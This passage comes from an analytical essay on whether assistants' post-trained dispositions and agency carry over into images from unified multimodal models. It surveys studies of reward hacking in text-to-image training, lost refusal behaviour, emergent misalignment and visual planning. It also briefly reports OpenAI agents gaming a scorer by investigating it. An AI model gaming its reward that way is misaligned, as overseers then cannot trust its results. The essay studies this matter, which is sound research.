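J = average of Aᵢ · log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here Aᵢ is the weight on output yᵢ, and π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability of that output given input xᵢ. If the output is an example from a dataset, Aᵢ is 1, and the training is ordinary imitation. If the model produced the output, Aᵢ comes from the rewards. Training on both kinds of output together keeps the model from collapsing into poor outputs and replaces the penalty D. When every attempt at a question fails, the program can place the correct answer at the end of a blank sequence and have the model fill in reasoning that leads to it.

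The resulting model did better than both the starting model and a version trained only on examples, across tasks that included mathematics and image editing. So reward training for text and for pictures can coexist in one model. A company with a "unified post-training stack", the phrase on OpenAI's whiteboard, might do something similar on a larger scale. *Understanding vs. Generation* (2026) also reports that understanding and generation can improve together. It traces the conflict between them to competing objectives, and eases it by having the model examine and refine its own picture. *UniGRPO* does not report any tests of understanding, so its gains in drawing may or may not have made understanding worse.

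### What the rewards teach

Nearly all of these rewards measure either how well a picture matches a request or how much people will probably like looking at it. A network trained on them would most naturally learn to draw what the prompt describes in a style that graders like. The six cups fit this well. This disposition is useful in an image model and makes the pictures depend more closely on the instructions, but the rewards don't specifically train the network to influence what happens after someone looks at a picture.

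A reward model that scores how well a picture matches its prompt might favour clean-up posters that look inviting. A company would have to base the reward on attendance, or on something closer to it than a grader's opinion, to teach the network which posters get people to come. None of the systems above does this.

Preference models complicate the point slightly, because their scores come closer to measuring an effect on people. Developers train these models on human choices between pictures, so a high score predicts that a person would pick this picture over another. A network trained on such scores has in a sense learned to affect viewers, but only in how they judge pictures side by side. It would receive the same reward even if nobody saw the pictures it made.

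### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is when a model raises its score in ways that defeat the purpose of the score. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied this in Janus-Pro in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the model with different rewards, each for up to about 3,000 steps, and tracked its scores on measures it was not being trained to improve.

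When the reward was a preference model called HPS, the pictures became vivid and then oversaturated. Their HPS and beauty scores rose, but they matched the prompt less well, and after about 1,200 steps the measurements began to collapse. When the reward was an object detector, the model drew simpler scenes with the objects in the middle, which raised the detector's scores but lowered the beauty scores. Combining the two rewards only partly helped.

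Training with any of the rewards also produced pictures with broken structure, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. The scorers were poor at detecting such faults, so the model lost little or no reward for them. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures, one sound and one flawed. HPS gave the sound picture the higher score in 108 pairs, barely better than chance, and the detector gave both pictures the same score in 143.

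To correct this, Hong and colleagues added a reward based on a vision-language model's judgment of whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. On the same pairs, this reward was right 80% of the time. Adding it to HPS raised the realism score on WISE from 0.45 to 0.58, while the beauty score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. But the model trained on HPS alone had already improved on the original Janus-Pro, which scored 0.36 for realism. Reward hacking can occur alongside real improvement, and may not be visible on a single benchmark.

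UniGRPO's developers met the same problem. When they trained without any penalty for moving away from the original model, the reward on new prompts rose and then fell, and textures became oversaturated. The usual penalty left grid patterns in the pictures by step 250. It compares the network's direction with the original network's but divides the difference by the amount of noise, so it nearly disappears at very noisy steps, and training can exploit that gap. They replaced it with

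penalty = ‖v − v_ref‖²

where v is the direction the network now gives and v_ref the direction the original network would have given. This applies equally at every noise level, and it kept the textures realistic.

Reward hacking can produce oversaturated pictures without agency, even though the network appears to have found a clever way to satisfy the scorer. Among the random variations in each group, the brighter pictures scored higher, so training made brightness more probable, and after many rounds the model drew nearly everything that way. A network could acquire this habit, much like that of the assistant that always draws a heron, without representing a scorer at all.

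Hong and colleagues' comparison is also close to the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed for agents. It changes which pictures earn a reward, and the behaviour changes from producing vivid scenes to producing plain ones. But this adaptation happens during training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the finished model would adapt to anything. One could test this by telling the oversaturating model that the viewers dislike bright colours, and that they want a muted poster because it would make them more likely to come. If the model had learned to please viewers, it should tone the colours down more than it would if simply asked for muted colours.

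OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 incident also pursued a score in ways nobody wanted, but they did so by investigating the scorer. A model that makes one picture for one score can't do that. Even if it had some tendency to investigate the scorer, this kind of training would neither reveal nor strengthen that tendency.

### Whether a denoising step is an action

A supporter of the inheritance argument could object that the developers describe image generation in terms of actions. In UniGRPO, each denoising step is formally an action that a policy picks, and training favours early steps that lead to a high final score. That sounds like choosing actions for their expected effects. Decision-process terms are also standard in this research, including work on diffusion models that contain no language model.

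The description is correct, and it would be inconsistent to count a token in a written reply as an action but not a denoising step. What counts against the objection is how little an action can do in this process. A denoising step changes the unfinished picture, and nothing else responds to it. No new information arrives between the first step and the last, apart from random noise. One can therefore treat the whole run as a single choice of picture, with the expected reward

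J = average of R(picture, prompt) over the pictures the model might draw

Whether the run has 25 steps or 250 affects how the program calculates its updates, but not which pictures earn a reward. The same is true of a written reply that gets one score. Training on single pictures is therefore much more like the training that makes a chatbot's answers pleasant than the training that makes it pursue tasks.

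In a long task, early actions change what the model will know and be able to do later. Suppose an assistant has a week to find volunteers for the clean-up. It might ask the organiser which poster worked last year, learn that people ignored the heron, try a picture of litter, look at the sign-ups and change the picture again. Asking the organiser recruits nobody by itself, but the answer improves what the assistant does afterwards, so a reward for the number of volunteers would strengthen the habit of asking. A model that draws one picture has nobody to ask and no results to check, so a score for the picture can't teach it to do either.

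The basic version of the method does not even try to work out which step was responsible for a good result. As Liu and colleagues explain in their survey, it gives the final advantage to every step alike, so the step that placed the heron gets the same credit as the one that sharpened its feathers. Newer variants are more discriminating. DenseGRPO predicts what the finished picture would look like from each intermediate stage, scores these predictions, and credits each step with the change:

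Δr = score of the prediction after the step − score of the prediction before it

Other methods start several pictures from the same intermediate stage and compare how they turn out. This training makes each step more like a separate decision with its own consequences, though those consequences are all still within the picture.

Making a picture becomes more like a long task when the model can see its own work and draw again, as ToolArtist does. A rough draft could then be worth making because its faults show the model what to change in the next picture. If the reward comes only after the last picture, training can favour drafts that help improve that picture over drafts that are good in themselves. Liu, Ye and colleagues name training over several rounds as the next step for UniGRPO, and *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses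 the same problem.

Training over several rounds of image generation would give a model a reason to plan across pictures. It would still be planning toward what the reward measures, which so far is whether the final picture matches the request. The images would serve a goal such as recruiting volunteers only if the model brought that goal from its other training or a developer included recruitment in the reward.

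## Whether what is trained in text shows up in images

Much of an assistant's post-training is in text. Premise 3 of the inheritance argument is that what the network learned from that training also governs its images. But training in text can affect images in more than one way, and one of those ways would have worked just as well with DALL-E.

### Three routes from text to a picture

Suppose a company trains an assistant, using only text, to choose publicity by how many people it brings in. After the training, the assistant's posters for a river clean-up show litter instead of the heron they showed before.

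The change may have reached the images through text. The assistant would write in a prompt, a caption or its reasoning that the poster should show litter, and the image side would draw what the text describes. Any generator that follows instructions can draw from such a description.

The effect of the text training may instead have reached the images through the model's internal vectors. In that case, the words are the same as before the training, but the language side computes different vectors from them, and the image side generates the image from those vectors. BAGEL and MetaQueries both pass vectors from the language side to the image side.

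Finally, the shared-weight route exists only if the model generates text and images with the same weights. In that case, the training also changed the weights that generate the poster, so the poster would change even if the words and vectors stayed the same.

The written route gives the inheritance argument little support, because the picture is an agent's work only in the sense that a commissioned picture is the work of the person who commissioned it. The internal route supports the argument more, because the picture then depends on things the assistant never put into words. The shared-weight route comes closest to what the argument describes.

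An experimenter could tell the routes apart by keeping a copy of the model from before the training and combining its parts with those of the retrained model. The words, the vectors and the drawing weights can each come from either copy, which gives eight combinations. Suppose the original copy draws litter on 20% of its posters and the retrained copy on 60%. If the original draws litter 50% of the time when it works from the retrained copy's descriptions, the written route accounts for 30 of the 40 points. If the figure rises to 58% when the original also receives the retrained copy's vectors, the internal route adds 8 points, and the drawing weights account for the remaining 2. Running all eight combinations is useful because the order of the swaps can affect these shares.

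Some designs make this easier than others. Training BAGEL on text alone leaves its image weights unchanged, so only the words and the vectors can differ. In a shared-token model, the same weights compute the vectors and choose the image tokens, so the experimenter would have to save the vectors one copy computed for the request and let the other copy draw from them. This probably works only if the training changed the model just slightly. A simpler first step is to give both copies the same description, with no mention of herons or litter, and stop them from writing anything more. If their posters still differ, differences in what the copies write can't be the whole explanation.

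### Drawing a fact learned in text

In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Niu, Jin and colleagues ran a similar experiment with facts instead of goals. They invented ten characters that could not have been in any model's training data. One of them, Kaelorix, is a blond boy who likes strawberries and sunflowers. For each character, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of a model on 40 text questions and answers, and kept the copy only if it could then answer every text question about that character.

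They then asked for pictures, such as one of Kaelorix's favourite fruit. In a harder test, the request described a character's attributes and the model had to draw the character. A vision-language model wrote a caption for each picture and compared the caption with the right answer.

| Model | Design | From the name to a picture | From the attributes to a portrait | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
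| BLIP3-o | Passed vectors | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-Image | Passed vectors | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| BAGEL | Shared attention | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Janus-Pro | Shared tokens | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| BAGEL, reasoning in text first | Shared attention | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.44 |

The models could state these facts in text but could hardly ever draw them. BAGEL's score rose about sevenfold when it reasoned in text before drawing, compared with drawing directly.

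Janus-Pro uses the shared-weight route but scored lowest, which counts against the inheritance argument. However, the scores are consistent with a test of only 50 pictures per model. If the test was that small, BLIP3-o got 8 right and Janus-Pro got 2, a difference too small to rank the designs. The effect of writing first is much better supported, at 22 right against 3.

The internal route in BLIP3-o did carry some relevant information. Niu and colleagues decoded the vectors at its query positions into words. When the request was for Kaelorix's favourite fruit, words about the character, such as "kid", were prominent at the middle queries. Words for strawberries appeared at the later queries and peaked at the last. The researchers liken this to reasoning that the model never writes down. Since BLIP3-o still drew the wrong thing most of the time, either the diffusion model loses much of this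 information or the decoded example was better than most.

There are two reasons to be cautious about drawing conclusions from these failures. First, facts learned by fine-tuning are brittle even in text. Models that have learned that A is B often can't say what B is, and the low scores for drawing a character from its attributes seem to reflect the same weakness. Second, dispositions may transfer to images differently from facts. To draw the strawberries, a model has to retrieve a specific fact about a particular boy. A general leaning towards cheerful scenes, or away from violent ones, could affect a picture without that retrieval.

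### Sums, codes and general knowledge

The same researchers also tested reasoning. Some prompts required the model to do arithmetic before drawing, such as "the same number of erasers as calculated by 3 - 2". They kept every answer below seven so that difficulty with drawing many objects would not affect the result. Other prompts set up a code, in which A might stand for 1 and 1 for a cat, and then asked for the animal that A stood for. These prompts came in pairs with the same rules but different answers, and a model scored only if it got both right.

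Without written reasoning, none of the four models averaged more than 0.05. BAGEL's average rose from 0.03 to 0.51 when it reasoned in text first. Niu and colleagues conclude that the image-generating part of these models mostly maps keywords to objects. Such a model would draw a heron on the clean-up poster because the prompt contains the word "heron", and a long argument about volunteers that never names a bird might have no effect on the image.

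The researchers then tried to train BAGEL to draw correct pictures without written reasoning. First, the model reasoned in writing and drew, and its understanding side picked out the correct pictures. The researchers then removed the reasoning and trained the model on just the requests and those pictures. After training on single-step sums, its score without written reasoning rose from 0.07 to 0.29 on those sums, and from 0.06 to 0.27 on harder sums it had not trained on. On the easiest codes, its score rose from 0 to 0.69.

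Training directly on the harder codes failed. The model learned to ignore the rules and always draw the same one of the two possible objects, which is right half the time. Starting with easy codes and moving to harder ones worked better and raised the score on the hardest from 0 to 0.27.

So developers can strengthen the link between what a model works out and what it draws, but they had to train it with pictures. This is a problem for premise 3 as it stands, which says that training in text is enough. It is less of a problem for a company that trains a model's words and images together, with one reward for both.

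*RealUnify* (Shi, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used more varied tasks, written by human annotators. For 600 of them, a model has to understand something, such as a scientific principle or the output of a short program, before it can draw the right picture. Each model attempted these tasks directly, and then in two steps, solving the problem in text and then drawing from its own answer. BAGEL scored 32.7% directly and 47.7% in two steps. Human judges, who checked the results for several models, scored BAGEL at 31.5% and 44.2%.

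BAGEL's gain varied widely by task. Its score rose from 7% to 40% on programs and from 46% to 74% on general knowledge, but only from 23% to 26% on mathematics. Shi and colleagues conclude that unified models have the knowledge these tasks need but can't use it while drawing. That describes BAGEL better than the others. Across the 11 open models, the median gain from working in two steps was 2.6 points, and only BAGEL and Ovis-U1 gained more than 4 points. The other models may have been unable to solve the problems in text, or unable to draw the solutions. The two-step version also included hints about how to divide up the task, which may account for some of the gain.

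Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, popularly called Nano Banana, scored 63.0% directly, more than any open model scored either way. It was not far behind a pair of strong specialists that communicated only in text, which reached 72.7% when Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problems and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 drew the answers. Nano Banana may have a much better internal link than BAGEL, or it may have worked out the answers in text that users don't see, and the score alone can't distinguish these explanations.

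Research since then has not closed the gap in open models. *What Generation Knows* (October 2026) still concludes that building one architecture "has not yet translated into effective synergy" between understanding and drawing. Pan and colleagues, who had a model score its own pictures, attribute the gap to developers usually training the two abilities separately, with little exchange between them. Learning to draw also seems to do little for understanding. In a comparison of more than 30 models, *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) found that unified models generally did worse at understanding images than the vision-language models they were built from.

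### Whether caution carries over

Safety training gives a model something closer to a goal than knowledge of what fruit a boy likes, because it makes the model act differently when it expects harm. If a model that had learned caution in text was also cautious when generating images, that would be better evidence for premise 3 than the strawberry example.

A language model's caution can carry over to images only if it survives the model's conversion into a unified model. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 2,939 harmful requests. They counted a response as safe only if it was harmless both on its own and in light of what the user wanted. When asked for harmful text, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded safely 98.1% of the time. Two unified models built on it, Tar-7B and BAGEL, did so 66.0% and 51.4% of the time.

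For 630 harmful text prompts, the researchers also measured the total probability that the first token of the reply would begin a refusal. It was 0.942 in Qwen2.5, 0.173 in Tar-7B and 0.0000178 in BAGEL. By this measure, BAGEL has almost entirely lost one of the most reliable habits of the trained assistant it descends from, even in text. This supports the concern that a copy of an assistant may lose the assistant's dispositions while learning to generate images.

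Peng and colleagues suggest that learning to generate varied pictures interferes with the precision that refusals need. But they did not train Qwen2.5 further on text alone for comparison, so ordinary forgetting during fine-tuning may fully explain why BAGEL shows so little caution in text. Whatever the cause, that lack of caution makes BAGEL a poor model for testing whether caution carries over from text to pictures.

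None of the open unified models that could make pictures from text refused a single harmful picture request. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the software around the models, which runs the drawing stage once a user asks for a picture and gives the model no opportunity to decline. The weights could still contain a disposition to refuse that the model has no way to act on. A fairer test would check whether the model draws something milder than the user requested.

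*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared text and image output more directly, using 6,802 scenarios and 15 models. The table shows what share of responses to requests made in text were harmful.

| Model | Harmful pictures | Harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 36.4% |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 54.5% |
| Show-o | 60.6% | 15.5% |
| Show-o2 | 65.8% | 54.1% |
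| Nexus-GEN | 42.6% | 43.1% |

Nearly every model appears less cautious with requests for pictures than with requests for text, and for GPT-5 the difference is a factor of four. Most refusals of text requests came from GPT-5 itself, in words, while all refusals of picture requests came from the surrounding system, which blocked them. Lee and colleagues describe this as a bias towards text in safety training.

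The two commercial rows are weaker evidence about carry-over within one network than they seem. For Gemini, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro for text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures. OpenAI's mainline models call a separate image model, so the GPT-5 row probably compares two networks as well. The pictures and texts also came from different lists of harmful targets, and one list may have been harder. If a filter blocks a request before the model can answer, the result doesn't show whether the model would have declined.

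The first Show-o model builds on the language model Phi-1.5 and the second on Qwen2.5. Harmful text rose by 38.6 points between the two versions, while harmful pictures rose by only 5.2. If the language model's dispositions governed the pictures, we would expect the two increases to be similar. But Phi-1.5 is a weaker model, and the first Show-o may have produced little harmful text because it wrote poorly. Lee and colleagues did find that more capable models tended to produce more harmful output.

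Skill distorts the picture results in the same way. In Lee and colleagues' tests, BAGEL's pictures were more often harmful than its text, but in Peng and colleagues' tests, 63.6% of its pictures were fully safe, compared with 51.4% of its texts. JanusFlow, a small unified model, had 76.2% safe pictures and 16.2% safe texts. It probably often failed to draw the harmful thing well enough for it to count, rather than being more cautious when drawing. The rate of harmful pictures depends on both what a model is disposed to draw and what it is able to draw, and benchmarks like these can't separate the two.

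Lee and colleagues also asked the models to judge their own output, and many agreed with outside judges only about 60% of the time. Even a model trained to be cautious can't decline to draw a picture because of harm it doesn't recognise.

Some experiments avoid part of this problem by intervening inside the models. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) takes a safety direction from a language model such as Mistral-7B, meaning a pattern in its internal vectors that goes with safe rather than unsafe content. It maps this direction into the internal vectors of an image generator and uses it to steer the generator at an adjustable strength. This reduced the share of unsafe pictures in Qwen-Image, Z-Image-Turbo and two FLUX models. Strong steering also made pictures match their prompts less well, gradually in one of the FLUX models and quickly in Z-Image-Turbo.

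This shows that the internal route can carry something like caution, and that text models and image generators represent safety similarly enough for a translation to work. But the researchers found the direction, translated it and added it themselves, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary safety training in text would shift an image generator's vectors the same way.

Harmful training offers another test, because its effects can spread to unrelated tasks. In the best-known case, a model trained to write insecure code became hostile in unrelated conversations. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied how this spread works in text. They compared how narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's internal activity on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, and found that the shifts overlapped to a moderate or high degree. The spread was uneven,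 and the model's activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which answers would go wrong.

Researchers could take the same measurements in a unified model while it draws. If insecure-code training shifted the activity at image positions as it does at text positions, the hostility could carry over into pictures. A stronger test would be to ask both the original and the retrained copy for the clean-up poster, using a fixed description, and count how many posters from each contain something menacing.

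### Fewer violations in thinking mode

OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 includes a large comparison between instant mode, which draws directly, and thinking mode, which reasons first. OpenAI wrote prompts to elicit pictures that break its rules and ran them in both modes. A grading model judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI counted the consensus judgment.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
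|---|---|---|
| Pictures made | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of those, share that the filters would catch | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Pictures that broke the rules and got past the filters | 27 (0.9%) | 58 (0.8%) |

Thinking mode has more pictures because its first run produced so few violations that OpenAI repeated the prompts to collect enough of them. Before filtering, thinking mode broke the rules less than a third as often as the other mode. With the filters included, the two modes let through about the same share of bad pictures.

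OpenAI credits this to the thinking model's Safe Completions training. For example, if a user wants a gory picture of an injured volunteer, the model might instead prompt for a picture of a volunteer with a bandaged hand. In this case, a disposition that OpenAI trained into a reasoning model has a large effect on the images.

According to OpenAI, though, the thinking model affects the picture by changing the written request it is generated from. DALL-E would also have drawn the bandaged hand if given the same request. The figures therefore support premise 3 only in the weak sense that an assistant's training can affect pictures by changing what the assistant asks for.

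These results don't rule out the other two routes. The network that draws might have some caution of its own, but other factors could explain why 78% of instant-mode pictures broke no rule. OpenAI also filters the training data, some of the prompts probably failed for unrelated reasons, and a chat model may have softened others by rewriting them. OpenAI's own explanation is plausible but unproven, because it did not report results for a thinking model without Safe Completions training. Longer reasoning or web searches may also have helped.

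OpenAI could test this by collecting the final prompts from thinking mode and giving them to the image model in instant mode. If violations fell to about 6.7%, the prompts would account for the entire difference. If they fell only to, say, 15%, something else in thinking mode would also be making the images safer, and an internal link between the reasoning and the drawing would be a good candidate. The test would not work if the thinking model also draws the images, which the card doesn't rule out. In that case, OpenAI could have the same model draw from the original request without writing anything first.

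### GPT-4o's comics about being shut down

The most discussed evidence against premise 3 is a small experiment in *Show, not tell*, which Tan and eggsyntax published on the forum LessWrong in April 2025. They asked GPT-4o about its own situation and compared its answers in text with its answers in images. When asked about being shut down, GPT-4o expressed sadness in 2 of 12 text answers, 11 of 12 comics, and 9 of 12 images of text.

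The images of text are the most useful part because they let us compare words with words. If the medium made no difference, a gap as wide as the one between 2 and 9 out of 12 would occur by chance about once in 80 comparisons. The gap between 9 and 11 could easily be chance. So something about asking for a picture probably changed the answer, and the drawing style of comics can't be the only reason.

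However, twelve attempts at each version is a small sample, and Tan and eggsyntax also report failed attempts at replication. This limits how far the result generalises beyond the system they tested.

The three explanations that eggsyntax considered lead to somewhat different expectations. If image output is like a base model, the pictures should follow whatever is common in the training data, where stories about AIs facing shutdown are often sad. If images are under implicit pressure because they share circuitry with text, they should fall between the base model and the assistant, and closer to the assistant as companies do more post-training. If image output is like written reasoning, pictures should show more of the assistant's manner the more closely they resemble an ordinary answer.

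All three treat the calm text answers as a product of post-training that affected the pictures weakly or not at all. If that is right, it counts against premise 3, since a trait the model learned in text did not reliably carry over to its images. That would not mean the comics reveal what GPT-4o really feels, because they are no better as evidence than Claude Opus 4's answer about paperclips.

Biddulph, who replied to the post with some tests of his own, argued that comics and notes lend themselves to drama. A comic about an AI that learns of its shutdown and doesn't mind has hardly any story, and people seldom photograph a note unless its message is striking. On this reading, Tan and eggsyntax changed the genre when they changed the medium, and GPT-4o followed the new genre's conventions.

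The two readings make different predictions about requests that separate genre from medium.

| Request about being shut down | If post-training barely reaches images | If the genre explains the sadness |
|---|---|---|
| A plain answer in text | Calm | Calm |
| The script of a comic, in text | Mostly calm | Sad |
| A drawn comic | Sad | Sad |
| A picture of a dull document, such as a completed form | Sad | Calm |

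The published counts correspond to the first and third rows, where both readings predict the same thing. The images of text would belong in the last row only if they looked like something dull, and Biddulph argues that notes don't look dull.

The genre reading seems likely to explain at least part of the result. A model that writes a tragic story on request still has its assistant training, and asking it for a comic about itself is close to asking for a story. In the persona account's terms, GPT-4o may have stopped answering as the Assistant and started playing a character in a comic. That would happen in text as well, and it would leave premise 3 about as plausible as before.

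But the readings overlap more than the table suggests. Post-training probably concentrates on ordinary replies, so it may have little effect on comic scripts for the same reason it has little effect on comics. The script could then be sad even though post-training barely affects images. The completed form would be a better test because a form calls for no drama, so there is little reason for it to be sad unless post-training has little effect on the pictures.

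Either reading also has to account for how ChatGPT made these pictures. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o's chat model called an image tool. If the chat model asked that tool for a robot with tears in its eyes, the sadness was already in the assistant's text, and the contrast between text and images would partly disappear. Repeating the experiment with OpenAI's newer image models could check this directly, because the API returns the rewritten prompt. If the prompt describes a calm robot and the robot in the picture is crying, the image model added the tears.

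## Pictures of plans and images used in planning

GPT-4o's comics about resisting changes to its goals at most depict a plan. An image can also be a step in planning, like a rough layout that a model draws, inspects and corrects. Or it can be an action, like an advertisement that an agent makes to raise sales and revises after seeing the sales figures. The same picture could play any of these roles, so its content alone isn't enough to tell which one it plays.

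The working definition of agency suggests asking of each image whether it would have been different if its effect had been different. For a picture of a plan, the effect is what a reader does with it. For an image used as a working step, the effect is what the model does next, and for an advertisement, it is the change in sales.

### A flowchart of a bank robbery

Suppose a user asks for a flowchart of a bank robbery, and the model draws boxes for the getaway car and the vault, with a branch for what to do if the alarm sounds. If the model would draw the same chart for a novelist as for a gang that meant to use it that night, the prospects of a real robbery did not influence the chart. In that case, the chart includes the alarm branch only because robbers in stories plan for things going wrong.

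The case is harder when the drawing does depend on what the reader will do. An assistant might draw the full chart for somebody designing a board game, but leave out how to disable the alarm when it suspects that the user is planning a real robbery. The chart passes the test because it changes with its likely effect, but the assistant changed it to prevent a robbery. The change would show that the model was pursuing the depicted plan only if the chart became more workable as a real robbery became more likely, even though the request stayed the same.

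A perfect drawing of a plan can do roughly as much harm as a plan the model pursues itself, because a person can carry it out. The same is true of the weapon schematics that OpenAI warned about. The difference is who pursues the plan. With the flowchart, it is the robber, who has to find a car, notice that the bank has changed its guards and decide whether to go on. If he loses his nerve, the robbery doesn't happen. A system that was pursuing the robbery would look for another way in, or another robber. Restricting what a model will draw helps keep people from carrying out harmful plans, but it does much less to stop a system from pursuing one itself, which calls for limits on what the system can do.

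### Planning in pictures, without text

If a model uses its own pictures to solve a problem, the pictures might contain its choices. This is hard to establish for a model that also writes, since it may have made the choices in words. *Visual Planning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by using the Large Vision Model, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on images and video. The model produces each picture as 256 image tokens.

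The model receives a picture of the starting position, v₀, and draws the position after one move. It then draws the next position from all the pictures so far:

v̂ᵢ ~ π(vᵢ | v₀, v̂₁ … v̂ᵢ₋₁)

Here v̂ᵢ is the i-th picture the model draws and π is its policy. Each move is the difference between one picture and the next, and the model never names it.

Xu and colleagues used three kinds of puzzle. In FrozenLake, a figure has to cross a grid without falling into holes. In Maze, it has to get from a green point to a red flag without passing through walls. In MiniBehavior, it has to fetch a printer and put it on a table, so it can pick up and drop things as well as move in four directions. The grids for the first two ranged from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6, and the tests used layouts that were not in the training data.

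Training had two stages. The model first learned from random walks, which taught it to draw legal moves without favouring any direction. Xu and colleagues then applied GRPO, with ten candidates for each next picture. A program compared every candidate with the previous picture to work out which move it showed. It then looked up how far the new square was from the goal, using distances from an ordinary search algorithm. The rewards were

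+1 for a legal move that brought the figure closer to the goal

0 for any other legal move

−5 for an illegal change, such as walking through a wall or vanishing

The large penalty makes gambling unattractive. If a candidate has a probability q of being illegal and otherwise makes progress, its expected reward is

(1 − q) − 5q = 1 − 6q

This is better than the 0 for a harmless detour only if q is below one in six.

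The table shows how often each system found a shortest route with no illegal moves, in per cent.

| System | Plans in | FrozenLake | Maze | MiniBehavior | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without training on the puzzles | Text | 72.0 | 21.5 | 37.6 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B), trained to imitate correct routes | Text | 68.6 | 60.9 | 31.3 | 53.6 |
| Vision model after random walks only | Pictures | 11.1 | 9.6 | 0.5 | 7.1 |
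| Vision model, trained to imitate correct routes | Pictures | 75.4 | 59.0 | 33.8 | 56.1 |
| Vision model after random walks and reinforcement learning | Pictures | 91.6 | 74.5 | 75.8 | 80.6 |

When both models learned by imitation, planning in pictures had hardly any advantage over planning in text. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which did not help text planning in the same way. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on FrozenLake with reinforcement learning, it reached 54.4% with the same reward and 60.1% with another, both below its score from imitation. They attribute this to misreading of the grid. When they had text models describe the grid before planning, about a quarter of the descriptions that used coordinates were wrong.

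The third and fifth rows are the most relevant to agency. Before reinforcement learning, the model drew legal moves that weren't directed at the goal, and afterwards it drew moves toward the goal. This comparison isolates the effect of reward better than the coin-flip experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where post-training also included imitation. It also shows that a model can make goal-directed choices in image tokens without first making them in written reasoning.

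The agency is limited, though. If somebody moves the flag, the drawn route should follow, but that would also happen with a model that had only learned to imitate good routes. A stronger test would change what the moves do, for example by making the holes harmless. Since the model takes no text, nobody could tell it about the new rule, and it would presumably keep avoiding the holes until it was retrained. The reward also made learning easier than it would be in a long task. The search algorithm had already identified which moves led towards the goal, so the model got credit at each step and didn't have to learn from a final result which early moves had helped.

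Much of the model's skill also depended on grid size. On 7 by 7 grids, one square wider than any in training, it solved 20.4% of the FrozenLake puzzles and 10.0% of the mazes. On enlarged MiniBehavior grids, it solved 0.4%.

The experiment makes it credible that a network could pursue a goal through the images it draws, which is one step in the inheritance argument. It does not show whether an assistant's images would inherit the assistant's agency, because this network was never an assistant and got its goal from rewards on its own pictures.

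### Whether planning needs the pictures

The text baselines from 2025 are now out of date. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested newer models on 100 pictures of mazes, and GPT-5.5 solved 96%. The models typically converted the picture into a grid of characters and then tried paths one step at a time. Planning in text can clearly work, though the mazes were different, so this figure can't be compared directly with the scores above.

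Drawing isn't necessary for Xu and colleagues' puzzles either. In *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model that processes the starting picture once, then tracks the figure's position in a single internal vector, which it updates after every move. It averaged 93.2% on the three puzzles, compared with 80.6% for the model that draws. Xiao and colleagues argue that redrawing the whole scene is wasteful when only the figure's position changes, and that each new picture can introduce an error that later ones repeat. After training on FrozenLake alone, their model solved 33.6% of the mazes, compared with 6.8% for the drawing model.

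Pictures help more when what the model must track is hard to describe in words. In *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL to solve problems either in text alone or in text interleaved with generated pictures. One task was to predict where the holes would be after a folded, punched sheet of paper was unfolded. Pictures improved the results, and the model using them needed less than a quarter as many training examples to match a version that described each state in words. Pictures also helped the model track a bouncing ball and work out how a stack of cubes looks from another side.

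Pictures made no notable difference in mazes or in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. To find out why, Wu and colleagues trained small networks to read the current position in a maze from BAGEL's internal vectors. Once BAGEL was fine-tuned on mazes, the networks did this almost perfectly, so the model already had the information a picture would have given it, even though its written reasoning left out the coordinates.

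The words and pictures serve different functions in these experiments. When Wu and colleagues added reinforcement learning, they rewarded only the written part and kept the pictures close to those of the earlier model. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes a similar division. Each picture predicts the result of a particular action, while the model makes decisions, such as whether to imagine another plan, through tokens it learns to produce. The picture then stays in the context as an observation.

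Such predictions are a hard case for the test of agency because a planner may depend on them completely, yet their content should not change to suit its goal. If a model imagines pushing a box to the left, the picture should show where the box would end up, even if that ruins the plan. The model exercises agency when it chooses which action to imagine and when it decides what to do after seeing the result. An agent may therefore be unable to plan without an accurate picture, even though the picture contains none of the agent's choices.

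In other systems, the image can determine which route the model takes. In *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026), a model first generates a small image of the path through a maze, then picks moves to fit it. Some of the mazes have several equally good routes, so the image can settle which one the model takes. *JUICE* (2026) describes a model that generates a drawing of the route and a list of moves together, each influencing the other. In one maze, the moves stayed fixed from the start and the drawing changed to match them. In another, the drawing was settled first and the moves changed. When the same system generated the two independently, it produced two different valid routes. An image from the same model may therefore determine the route in one case and only illustrate it in another.

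### When a drawing changes the answer

A picture that appears between a question and an answer may have no effect on the answer. One can test this by changing the picture, keeping the text the same and seeing whether the answer changes.

In *Can image generation help visual reasoning?*, Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026) did this with questions about small objects in large photographs. For each question, a model wrote a hint describing a picture that would help, then answered under three conditions.

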